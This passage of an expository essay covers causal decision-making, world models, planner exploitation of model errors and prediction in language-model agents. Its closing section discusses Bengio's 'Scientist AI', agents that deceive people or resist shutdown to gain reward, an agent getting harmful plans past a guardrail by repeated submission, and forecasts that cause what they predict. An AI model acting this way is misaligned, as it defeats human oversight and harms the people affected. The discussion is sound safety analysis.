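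The biased estimate also has the smaller expected squared error, 0.31 compared with 4. This case is therefore a reason not to insist on unbiased estimates, but it doesn't show that a less accurate estimate can lead to better decisions. A third estimate, with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1, does show this. Its expected squared error is 26, but it almost never falls below zero because its bias moves it further above that threshold.

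Fernández-Loría and Provost derive a general condition. Let m be the distance from the threshold to the true effect, and b the distance by which bias pulls the estimate back towards the threshold. The chance of a wrong decision depends on how many standard deviations separate the estimate's mean from the threshold. That number is (m − b)/σ₁ for the biased estimate and m/σ₂ for the unbiased one, where σ₁ and σ₂ are their standard deviations. The biased estimate therefore decides better if

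b/m < 1 − σ₁/σ₂.

In the first example, b/m is 0.5 and the right-hand side is 0.875. If b is negative, as it is for the third estimate, the bias makes the right decision more likely. If b is larger than m, the estimate's mean is on the wrong side of the threshold, and more data makes the wrong decision more likely.

The same bias can reverse the decision for one person but not for another. If the true effect were 0.3 instead of 1, a downward bias of 0.5 would lower the estimate's mean to −0.2. The biased estimate would then lead to the wrong decision 79 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for the unbiased estimate. In the sepsis example, hidden severity made a drug that raised recovery by 15 percentage points appear to lower it by 13. This 28-point bias was almost twice the distance from the true effect to the threshold, so no quantity of hospital records would have led to the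 right decision.

### Confounded records or a small experiment

This trade-off matters to firms because they usually have many records of past behaviour, which are confounded, and few records from experiments. Fernández-Loría and Provost compared the two kinds of data using 7,700 simulated data sets from a 2016 causal inference competition. They introduced confounding by adding a fixed amount to the outcomes of treated people, which made the average effect look too large or too small.

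When the average effect looked 50 per cent too small, there were 839 data sets in which a model trained on the confounded records made decisions at least as good as one trained on an experiment. There were 1,671 when the effect looked 50 per cent too large. The experiment therefore usually led to better decisions, but it has a cost because the firm treats people at random while it lasts. In about half of the data sets where this cost affected whether to experiment, an experiment on 4,000 people was worthwhile only if the firm could apply the results to more than about 120,000 other people. These tests may make confounded records look more useful than they are, because real confounding can change the order in which people are ranked, whereas the tests shift everyone's estimate by the same amount.

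A second test used data from the advertising company Criteo, which had shown adverts to a random 85 per cent of nearly 14 million users. The adverts raised the share who visited the advertiser's website by 1.03 percentage points. To imitate a firm that aims its adverts at likely visitors, Fernández-Loría and Provost took half of the data and found the feature that best predicted visits. They removed the tenth of users with the lowest values of that feature from those who had seen the advert, and the tenth with the highest values from those who had not. They also hid the feature from the models. In the remaining 6.3 million records, the advert seemed to raise the share who visited by 4.08 points.

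A model trained on these records still overestimated the average effect after adjusting for the other features. A model trained on a random sample of 50,000 users came much closer. But the confounded model was generally better at choosing whom to target, except when the firm could target only a small fraction of users. A larger experiment would not have paid for itself if the firm planned to target 30 per cent of users.

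The journal that published an earlier statement of their argument also published commentaries by Eckles (2022), McFowland (2022) and Shalit (2022), all titled *Commentary on "Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation"*. Eckles accepts the distinction but attributes part of it to estimates having many uses. A firm may use one experiment to decide whether to launch a product, to decide how many engineers to assign to it and to predict results in another country. An estimate good enough for the launch decision may mislead the firm about the other two. He also points out that if many people's true effects are close to the threshold, small errors can change the decisions about them.

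McFowland objects that, in practice, one generally cannot tell whether bias pushes an estimate towards the right decision or away from it. A model may overestimate the effect on one person and underestimate it on another. Someone who cannot check which way the bias pushes has a good reason to prefer an unbiased model, because its estimates become reliable as data accumulate.

In their *Rejoinder* (2022), Fernández-Loría and Provost discuss several of the commentators' points as subjects for research, and in their 2025 paper they partly answer this one. They prove that, under certain assumptions, confounded estimates still rank people correctly by how much they would benefit from treatment. This holds, for example, when everybody has a better than even chance of being treated, and the people more likely to be treated both benefit more and would have better outcomes than others if nobody were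 treated. An analyst can check whether the recorded features fit this pattern, as they did in the Criteo data, but this doesn't guarantee a good ranking because the hidden causes might not fit it. A small experiment is a better check, because it can compare two targeting policies directly even when it is too small to estimate effects for each kind of person.

### Targeting people by what they would do anyway

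A still simpler method is to predict who would buy without an advert and show the advert to the most likely buyers, without estimating its effects. Fernández-Loría and Provost (2022), in *Causal Classification*, argue that this can work better than effect estimation in some settings. On the Criteo data, targeting based on a model of customers who had not seen the advert worked at least as well as targeting based on a causal tree, a decision tree built to estimate effects.

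One reason is that outcomes are much easier to estimate than effects. Suppose that about 4.7 per cent of a group visit a website without seeing an advert, and the advert raises that rate by 1.03 percentage points. With 10,000 people who have seen the advert and 10,000 who haven't, the standard error is about 0.21 points for the visit rate without the advert and 0.31 points for the effect. The visit rate is about 22 times its standard error, while the effect is about three times its own. If the people with high visit rates are also those whom the advert affects most, a precise prediction of the visit rate can rank people by how much the advert affects them better than a noisy estimate of the effect can.

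The people most likely to have a bad outcome are often not the ones an intervention helps most. The marketing researcher Eva Ascarza (2018), in *Retention Futility*, analysed two field experiments in which companies tried to stop customers from leaving. The customers most likely to leave were not necessarily the best targets, and choosing customers by their response to the offer kept significantly more of them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes a similar result for help with finding work. A model had improved predictions of how long people would claim unemployment benefit, but the predicted duration was generally unrelated to how much the help improved their outcomes.

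*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) reports a field experiment with over 53,000 American students that tested reminders to renew financial aid applications. The reminders worked best on students with an intermediate chance of applying. Targeting the students least likely to apply on their own, which seems sensible, was counterproductive and did significantly worse than targeting based on estimated effects.

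*When Do Experiments Improve Treatment Prioritization?* (2022) describes a model that could explain this. Each person has an underlying inclination and acts if it crosses a threshold, and a treatment raises everybody's inclination by the same amount. Suppose that, in a common version of this model, a reminder multiplies everyone's odds of applying by 1.65:

| Chance of applying without a reminder | Chance with a reminder | Effect in percentage points |
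|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 3 |
| 44% | 56% | 12 |
| 95% | 97% | 2 |

The reminder has the most effect on people who are nearly undecided. Very few users in the Criteo data visit the website, so most are probably in the upper rows, where a higher predicted chance goes with a larger effect. The students are probably spread over the whole table, so neither end of the ranking is the best place to start.

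A firm that believed this model would need an experiment only to estimate the one number by which the treatment shifts everyone. In the financial-aid experiment, a model of this kind outperformed a causal forest, which estimates effects separately for many kinds of people. But it assumes that the treatment has the same effect on everyone with the same predicted outcome. This was evidently false for the unemployed people, whose predicted duration had no general relation to the benefit. A compromise is to measure the average effect among people with similar predictions, which lets the effect vary with the prediction in any pattern.

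### Accurate predictions that do harm

In medicine, acting on a predicted outcome can harm patients and also produce data that seem to justify the decision. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) analyse this problem in *When Accurate Prediction Models Yield Harmful Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*. In their example, a hospital decides who should have radiotherapy by predicting how long patients with advanced cancer will live. Fast-growing tumours may respond better to radiation, but patients with these tumours have a worse prognosis, so withholding a burdensome treatment from them may seem humane.

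Here are some figures for such a hospital, where half the patients have fast-growing tumours:

| | Six-month survival with radiotherapy | Six-month survival without it |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing tumour | 40% | 20% |
| Slow-growing tumour | 60% | 60% |

A hospital has so far given every patient radiotherapy. A model trained on its records correctly predicts survival of 40 per cent for patients with fast-growing tumours and 60 per cent for the rest. The hospital then decides to treat only patients whose predicted survival is above 50 per cent. This withholds radiotherapy from the only patients it helps, those with fast-growing tumours. Their survival falls to 20 per cent, and overall survival falls from 50 to 40 per cent.

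A common measure of a predictive model is the chance that it ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, counting ties as half. This rose from 0.60 before the change to 0.71 afterwards because the new policy widened the gap between the two groups. Somebody who monitored only this measure would conclude that the model was working well.

The hospital could notice the harm by checking whether 40 per cent of patients with fast-growing tumours still survived. But if it retrained the model on recent records, the new model would correctly predict 20 per cent survival and recommend the same policy. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model's predicted probabilities are correct both before and after doctors start to use it, using it has not changed patients' outcomes, so some of a useful model's original predictions should become wrong once doctors use it.

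This failure can occur without a confounder. Every patient in the original records received radiotherapy, so the model correctly predicts outcomes with radiotherapy but provides no information about outcomes without it. Deciding whether to give a patient radiotherapy requires both predictions.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a case where the original treatment varied between patients. In records of patients with pneumonia, those with asthma were less likely to die because hospitals gave them intensive care. A model that used this pattern would predict their survival accurately as long as that care continued. If a hospital used the model to decide who could safely stay at home, patients with asthma would lose the intensive care that had kept their risk low.

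A hospital can avoid both mistakes by predicting the outcome under each available treatment. Accurate predictions under the old policy don't show whether the model helps patients, so the hospital has to compare patients' outcomes under the old policy and the new one, ideally in a randomised trial.

### How planning finds a model's errors

An agent that plans with a world model may compare thousands of sequences of actions and choose the one with the highest predicted return. A sequence can rank first because it is good or because the model overestimates its return, so the chosen sequence tends to return less than predicted.

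Smith and Winkler (2006) call this effect the optimizer's curse in a paper of that name. Suppose that three options are all worth exactly 0, and that our estimates of them are unbiased and independent, with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so we should expect to be disappointed by that amount although no single estimate is biased. In general,

E[maxᵢ (μᵢ + εᵢ)] ≥ maxᵢ μᵢ,

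where μᵢ is the true value of option i and εᵢ is an error that averages zero. The gap grows with the number of options. With ten it is 1.54, and with the roughly ten million sequences of ten steps that five actions allow, it would be more than 5. A real model's errors are not independent across sequences, which reduces the gap but seldom removes it.

Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with prior knowledge about the options. Suppose that true values vary between options with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the errors also have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of ten estimates is then 2.18 on average, but the true value of that option averages 1.09. Halving each estimate gives the option's expected true value. When some estimates are noisier than others, the correction can also change the decision. An estimate of 3 with an error standard deviation of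 2 shrinks to 0.6, while an estimate of 1.5 with an error standard deviation of 0.5 shrinks to 1.2, so the second option is better.

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) give a striking example of a planner's overestimates in *World Models*. They trained an agent inside a learned model of a video game in which monsters throw fireballs, and the score is the number of time steps the agent survives. In one version the agent discovered that, if it moved in a certain way, the monsters in the model never fired. The real monsters did. Ha and Schmidhuber found that they could reduce the problem by making the model's predictions more random, which they controlled with a setting called temperature:

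| Temperature of the model | Score inside the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the agent scored slightly less in the real game than an agent that acted at random, which scored 210. A more random model is harder to exploit because a trick that depends on one precise prediction no longer works reliably, but too much randomness makes the game hard to learn.

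A world model with better average accuracy may not lead to better decisions. Designers usually train the model to predict the next state well across all the recorded data, but then use it to find actions with a high return. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) calls this objective mismatch, and reports that models with better prediction scores did not always lead to better control. Lambert and colleagues also altered a model for balancing a pole so that the agent performed much worse, although the model predicted recorded data about as well as before. Errors in a few states that the planner relies on can ruin a plan while barely changing the average error over thousands of states.

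Lambert and colleagues suggest giving more weight in training to states near good trajectories. Value-equivalent models go further and are trained only on what is needed for planning. Both approaches make the model most accurate where the current goal requires it, so it may be less useful for another goal.

Other remedies limit how much the planner relies on the model. One is to plan only a few steps ahead. A model with a 98 per cent chance of predicting each step correctly has a 90 per cent chance of getting five steps right but only a 36 per cent chance of getting fifty right. Many agents also replan after every real step, so an error affects only one action before the agent observes the result.

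Another remedy is to train several models on the same data and treat their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty for uncertainty from the predicted reward:

r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λu(s, a),

where r̂ is the model's prediction, u is its estimated error and λ determines how cautious the agent is. With λ = 1, an unfamiliar action with a predicted reward of 10 and an uncertainty of 4 is worth 6, less than a familiar one with a predicted reward of 7 and an uncertainty of 0.5. The agent may miss a better action this way. The penalty also fails if all the models make the same mistake, as they would if they had all learned from the same confounded records.

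An agent that can act in the environment can also correct its model by trying the plan and retraining on what happens. This corrects overestimates quickly, because the agent chooses the actions it overrates and sees that they are worse than expected. It may never correct an underestimate, because the agent avoids the action and collects no new data about it. Agents that learn offline can't try their plans or retrain on the results, which is why methods like MOPO make them cautious.

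### What a bare decision rule leaves out

Since better effect estimates don't always improve decisions, one could learn only which action to take, as the best method in the Spotify study did. The resulting rule is a policy, with a policy's limitations. Fernández-Loría and colleagues point out that a model of outcomes can also be used to estimate effects and choose assignments, while a model of assignments provides only the assignments.

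The first difficulty is that there may not be enough money to follow the rule. Suppose a rule recommends a drug for 1,000 patients, but the hospital can afford only 200 doses. The drug raises the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points for 200 patients and by 5 points for the other 800. Giving the doses to the patients who benefit most adds 100 recoveries on average, while choosing 200 patients at random adds 28. The rule is correct for every patient but doesn't identify the 200 who benefit most. If treatments also differ in price, the hospital needs to know each treatment's effect relative to its cost.

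Legal and ethical conditions can require predictions too. In an example from Fernández-Loría and colleagues, a government gives priority for housing subsidies to a protected group, except for people whose predicted income is high or whose income the subsidy would hardly raise. Officials need to predict outcomes to apply the first exception and effects to apply the second. They may also want to help the people in greatest need instead of those who would gain most, and a rule trained to maximise the total gain can't identify who is in greatest need.

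A rule also contains no information about outcomes that its designers left out of the reward. Spotify wanted more listening, more paying subscribers and fewer people leaving, but the researchers used the number of streams as the reward because it was less noisy and available for everyone. If an algorithm increased streams and drove subscribers away, the rule would keep recommending it. Someone with separate estimates of both effects could see the conflict and decide how much each one mattered.

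McFowland is concerned with fairness and with people who have to use a model's advice. A doctor who receives the recommendation "treat" can't tell whether the expected benefit outweighs something that only she knows about the patient. He also imagines a firm that advertises expensive loans to anybody whose chance of bringing in enough extra revenue is above 50 per cent. If that chance is slightly above 50 per cent for members of a minority and slightly below it for otherwise identical people, every member of the minority sees the advert and nobody else does. People would need to see the estimated chances, not just the rule, to know that a tiny difference had led to completely different treatment.

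An auditor can still use data from an experiment to estimate what the average outcome would be if everybody followed a bare rule. Importance sampling, the method behind the AI Clinician's score, gives her an unbiased estimate because the experiment assigned treatments at random. She can repeat the calculation for each group of people. But to find out whether the loans harmed the people who took them, she would need a record of that harm, which a firm that measures only revenue doesn't have.

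## Prediction and reward in language models and other current AI systems

Many current AI systems combine a policy and a predictive model in one neural network, because developers train them in several ways. A large language model first learns to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, in a large collection of text. Developers may then train it to copy recorded actions, such as a programmer's commands, and to maximise a reward, such as the number of tests its code passes. Some also train it to predict what it will observe after each of its actions.

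| Training signal | Question the system learns to answer |
|---|---|
| Predicting text | What comes next in a document like this? |
| Imitating recorded actions | What would the person in the records do here? |
| Maximising reward | Which action here leads to the most reward? |
| Predicting the next observation | What will follow this action? |

Zhu points out that predicting text can train a model to answer several of these questions, depending on the text. The model has to predict an action to continue "He saw a pedestrian, so he", and a consequence to continue "he braked on the ice, and the car". But people mostly write about actions that someone chose for a reason, so a model trained on these accounts can inherit their confounding. Text also contains reports of experiments, which are better evidence of what actions do.

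### Whether predicting text teaches what will happen

Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, denies that language models have a model of the world. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argues that they can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. People have models of the world, and a program can mimic people without having one. In a conversation, the next token is the program's own action, and training never compares a prediction with the world's response to that action. The program also doesn't learn from a surprising response.

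Patel replies that a language model will predict a user's response if asked, and that it can notice a failing approach to a maths problem and try another. Sutton answers that a system isn't really predicting if it doesn't change when the prediction turns out wrong. He also treats mathematics as a separate case, because a program can compute the consequences of assumptions but has to learn the consequences of actions in the physical world.

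Sutton is right that training on text doesn't test a model's own actions. But the words that follow "I dropped the glass and it" usually describe what happened to a glass, so a model that learns to predict them also learns something, indirectly, about falling glasses. His point about surprise concerns whether a system keeps learning, not what it has already learned. A tide table, for example, contains predictions even though it doesn't revise them.

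A harder question is how much accurate prediction tells us about what a network has learned. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network to predict the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems accounted for over 99.99 per cent of the variation in position. They then trained it further on examples of the force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

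F ∝ m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. When they searched for the formula that best described the network's answers, they found a different one in each of five samples of solar systems. None resembled Newton's law, and three didn't include the distance at all.

The test is demanding, because a planet's own mass hardly affects its path around a much heavier sun. A comparison model that did recover the law was given the masses as input. But the network could have calculated distance from the positions, so the difficulty of inferring masses doesn't explain why the formulas omit distance. Someone can predict where a planet will be next week without the law, but needs it to predict what would happen if a rocket pushed the planet off course.

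Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap in networks trained on moves in the board game Othello. When they trained these networks further to reconstruct the board, the networks sometimes produced a wrong board that allowed the same legal moves as the real one. The networks seem to have kept the information useful for predicting the next move, much as MuZero keeps the information useful for planning. These were specialised networks, so the results don't show how large the gap is in a language model trained on far more varied data.

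### When a model treats its own action as evidence

A network that predicts records well can fail in another way when it starts to act, by treating its own action as evidence about facts it can't see. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this failure delusion. In the paper's simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A network trained on records of which boxes the expert opened and what was inside correctly predicts that the expert will find the prize.

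Now suppose the network chooses a box itself. It doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks at random. It then predicts the prize with certainty, because every opened box in its records contained one. The repair is to treat the choice as an intervention:

P(prize | do(a)) = Σ P(θ) P(prize | θ, a) = 1/2,

where θ is the location of the prize and the sum runs over both boxes. The choice leaves P(θ) unchanged. The FuzzyBear planner made the same kind of mistake about hugging bears, but here the network may also base its later actions on the mistake.

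Ortega and colleagues demonstrate this with five gambling machines. The best one pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. An expert plays the best machine 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. An imitator is given all these figures but not told which machine is best. If it treats its own first play, which is random, as if the expert had chosen it, the odds that this machine is the best rise by a factor of 0.6/0.1 = 6. A loss then reduces them by a factor of 0.75/0.25 = 3, so the odds double each time the imitator plays the machine and loses. After one loss, its estimate of the chance that the machine is best has risen from 20 to 33 per cent, when it should have fallen to 8.

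In one run of 20 plays, the deluded imitator played the same inferior machine 19 times and won five times. In another run it settled on the best machine, and in a third it mostly settled on a different inferior one. When the imitator treated its plays as interventions, it chose the best machine on at least four of the last five plays in all three runs.

A language model can make this mistake with its own sentences. Someone who writes "the shop closes at six" usually knows when the shop closes. A model that writes the sentence as a guess may then continue as though a well-informed person had written it. Ortega and colleagues warn that if such text enters the training data, retraining will reinforce the model's errors. The problem is small when other observations reveal the hidden facts, such as when the user has supplied the opening hours.

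Reinforcement learning normally avoids delusion because it uses an action only to predict what comes next, never as evidence about what was already true. For imitators, Ortega and colleagues propose training in which the learner acts and the environment responds to that action. An expert who knows the hidden facts then shows what the right action would have been, and the learner trains on that answer.

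This requires an expert who is present during training. A learner that has only recordings may choose box 2 where the expert chose box 1, and the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Recordings that begin with box 2 don't show it either, because they come from games where the prize was in box 2. More recordings of the same kind would not help, and Ortega and colleagues describe learning from recordings alone as an open problem.

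### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

A system trained on records alone can nevertheless learn how to discover causes. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* for systems that can act after training.

Their first environment has five variables, A to E, with a new set of causal links in every episode. The agent has five steps to set variables and observe the effects, and then must make a given variable as large as possible. An expert program sets each variable in turn, works out the links and chooses the best intervention. The researchers trained a network to copy the expert's actions, without letting it act. D had no effect on E in any training episode, even indirectly, but was the strongest influence on E in the test episodes.

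The network earned close to the maximum reward in these tests. Its choices matched the expert's significantly more often than those of four simpler rules did. Two of those rules used correlations, one repeated the action that had produced the highest value of the target, and one used the action that had changed the target most. In a version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered. The network learned to test exactly those five, including in combinations that did not appear in training.

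This is consistent with Ortega and colleagues' result. The expert in the box game acts on hidden knowledge, so its action reveals where the prize is. Lampinen and colleagues' expert starts without knowing the links and finds them through experiments whose results the network also sees. Copying its actions therefore doesn't create false evidence.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that had trained only on text. In a game described in words, objects differed in colour, shape and texture, and one of these features determined which object earned a reward. The model could change an object's features to find out which one mattered. Its instructions included four worked examples, in which only two of the three features mattered. It could still solve games in which the third feature mattered, but only if the examples included explanations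 or reasoning.

Explanations can also resolve confounding. In another experiment, the rewarded object in training always had a unique colour, a unique shape and a unique texture, so networks could not tell from the rewards which feature mattered. Networks that also learned to predict explanations about shape later chose the object with the unique shape when the three features no longer coincided. The Pong agents had no such guidance on whether to follow the ball or the opponent's paddle.

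All these records contained interventions and their results, and the causal structures were small. Lampinen and colleagues don't claim that passive learning works as well as active learning. Their results show that what a passive learner can discover depends on whose actions are in the records and what those people knew.

### Training agents to predict what their actions do

A language-model agent trained by reward acts for itself, so it produces its own records of actions and results. Standard training uses these records only to make successful actions more likely. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, also train the agent to predict each observation that followed an action:

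total loss = reward loss + λ × prediction loss.

The weight λ is 1 minus the agent's average return as a share of the maximum, so prediction counts most when the agent is doing badly. They tested the method on household tasks described in text (ALFWorld) and on a simulated online shop (WebShop), using a model with 1.5 billion parameters:

| Training | Household tasks completed | Shopping tasks completed |
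|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 70.0% | 60.6% |
| Reward and prediction | 77.9% | 68.6% |
| Reward and prediction, with results paired with the wrong actions | 72.2% | 61.2% |
| Reward and prediction, with random tokens as results | 69.8% | 60.8% |
| Reward and prediction, with the usual loss for text | 68.5% | 57.2% |

The third and fourth rows show that most of the gain came from learning which action led to which result. The last row shows that learning to predict can also hinder the agent, because observations include product names and serial numbers that no agent could predict. If the model gives the actual token a probability p, the usual loss corrects the model with a strength of 1 − p, while the loss used by Lu and colleagues corrects it with a strength of p(1 − p). For a token with a probability of 0.01, the strength falls from 0.99 to about 0.01, so noise has much less effect on training.

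A model with 7 billion parameters gained less, 3 points on household tasks and 4 on shopping tasks. The gains were largest where training on reward alone had failed. One 3-billion-parameter model had almost never succeeded at the shopping tasks, so it had almost no reward to learn from, and its success rate there rose from 4 to 62 per cent.

*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) trains prediction first. The agent earns 1 if its prediction of the next observation is close enough in meaning to the real one, and 0 otherwise. Only afterwards does it earn rewards for completing tasks. The second test here, τ²-Bench, simulates customer service:

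| Training | Household tasks completed | Customer-service tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 13.0% | 31.9% |
| Prediction only | 32.6% | 38.8% |
| Task reward only | 81.0% | 38.0% |
| Prediction, then task reward | 87.9% | 43.7% |

Training on prediction alone helped about as much as training on task reward in the customer-service tasks, but far less in the household tasks. After this training, the share of invalid requests to software tools in the customer-service tasks fell from 24.9 to 8.8 per cent. An agent trained on the same data, but rewarded only for the format of its answers, hardly improved.

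These results show that learning to predict can improve an agent's actions. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) directly measured whether agents also become better predictors, using tasks in a computer terminal. It compared explicit predictions in a model's reasoning with what the computer did next. Training the model as a world model with reinforcement learning raised the share of correct predictions from 69.9 to 78.3 per cent. In one case, the trained model correctly predicted that a mail server would reject a message before reaching the setting the model had planned to change, so the model changed a different setting.

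That training targeted prediction, so the result doesn't show that rewards for completing tasks would have the same effect. Richens and colleagues' theorem guarantees an accurate model only in agents that are competent at many goals that take many steps.

It can also be unclear why prediction training helps. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) describes controls that change the facts an agent learns about its environment but keep the prediction task the same. It also compares how often an agent succeeds on a single attempt with how often it succeeds at least once in 64 attempts. If only the single-attempt rate improves, the agent has probably become better at choosing among solutions it could already find.

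The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) notes that a predicted observation can be close in meaning to the real one and still lead to a different decision. One method it covers, which resembles value equivalence, scores a prediction by whether a fixed policy would be as likely to take the recorded next action after the predicted observation as after the real one.

### An agent trained inside a world model

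In Dreamer 4, from Google DeepMind, an agent practises entirely inside a learned model. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained it on 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing the video game Minecraft, in three stages:

1. A network learns to predict the video from earlier frames and the player's mouse and keyboard actions.
2. The same network learns to copy the players' actions and to predict the reward for each of 20 tasks.
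3. The policy improves by reinforcement learning on imagined play, with a penalty for straying far from the copied policy.

The agent never played the real game during training. In 1,000 one-hour test games, it made an iron pickaxe 29 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for an agent built by training a general vision and language model through imitation. It found a diamond in 0.7 per cent of games, making it the first agent to do so after learning only from recordings. Experienced players take about 20 minutes to find one.

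Two details of the design guard against confounding. The policy receives information from the world model, but the world model receives no information about which task the policy is attempting, so it can't predict a diamond just because the agent is looking for one. Hafner and colleagues also trained the video predictions on a uniform sample of the recordings. Training them on extracts chosen because the player completed a task would have made success look too easy.

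An earlier Minecraft model called Oasis may have made such a mistake. When a person placed a few blocks inside the model, large structures appeared that nobody had built. Hafner and colleagues attribute this to Oasis modelling the game's mechanics poorly. One possible reason is that players who place a few blocks often go on to build something, so the model predicted the player's future actions along with the effect of the present one. People could complete 14 of 16 test tasks inside Dreamer 4's model and 5 inside the larger version of Oasis.

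Dreamer 4's model learned mostly from video alone. When only 100 hours of the recordings included the players' actions, its predictions gained 85 per cent of the benefit of having all the actions, by one measure of image accuracy, and the full benefit by another.

### Proposals for a predictor without a policy

Dreamer 4 began as a predictor, and its developers turned it into an agent by adding rewards. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose leaving out that step. Their "Scientist AI" would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. One part would propose theories that could explain the data, and another would answer questions by averaging over them:

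P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(theory | data) P(answer | question, theory).

Suppose a system is estimating the risk that a plan will cause serious harm. The risk is 0.1 per cent under a theory with a 95 per cent probability, and 40 per cent under a rival theory with a 5 per cent probability. The weighted average is about 2 per cent. If the system used only the most probable theory, its estimate would be about 20 times smaller.

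Bengio and colleagues argue that this design avoids the dangers of reward and imitation. A capable agent may find that it can increase its reward by deceiving people or preventing them from switching it off. A system that imitates people may copy their goals, including self-preservation. A system that learns to explain a fixed set of data gains nothing from changing the world. Bengio and colleagues also want the system to distinguish "somebody wrote this" from "this is true". This would partly meet Sutton's objection, because the system would treat what people say as evidence about the world rather than as the thing to predict.

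However, a short program could turn such a predictor into an agent by listing the possible actions, using the predictor to estimate how likely each is to achieve a goal, and carrying out the one with the highest estimate. The clinic's policy came from its causal model in this way. The program would also tend to choose actions whose success the predictor overestimates.

Supporters can reply that a person would then have written the goal into the program, where others could inspect it, instead of the goal emerging unnoticed from training. Bengio and colleagues also suggest using the predictor as a guardrail that blocks another agent's action if the probability of harm is too high. Although the guardrail doesn't search for the best action, the agent it supervises might. If the guardrail wrongly approves 1 per cent of harmful plans, and its errors are independent, an agent that submits 100 such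 plans has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one approved. The safety of a predictor therefore depends on what people connect to it and how often other systems can query it. The proposal removes one source of dangerous goals, but people could still build agents.

A second objection is that published predictions can change what they predict, as the radiotherapy model's did. Suppose a bank has a 10 per cent chance of failing if the forecast is 10 per cent, but a forecast of 99 per cent would cause a panic that made failure 99 per cent likely. Both forecasts would be accurate, but the expected squared error is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for the first and 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 for the second. A system trained to minimise its error after publication would therefore get a lower error by causing the panic, and would have become an agent whose goal is to make the world predictable.

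Training only on past events avoids this incentive because no forecast can change them, but the incentive could return if developers retrain the system on events that its forecasts influenced. *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rorke, 2017) suggests hiding some answers at random and scoring the system only on those. A forecast that nobody reads can't start a panic, so the system can't improve its score by predicting a panic in order to cause one.

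The system would then forecast what happens if nobody reads its answer, which may differ from what happens after publication. A regulator deciding whether to publish needs the probability of failure under each possible announcement, P(failure | do(announce f)), where f is the forecast. A good causal model could estimate these effects of announcing and leave the choice of announcement to the regulator.
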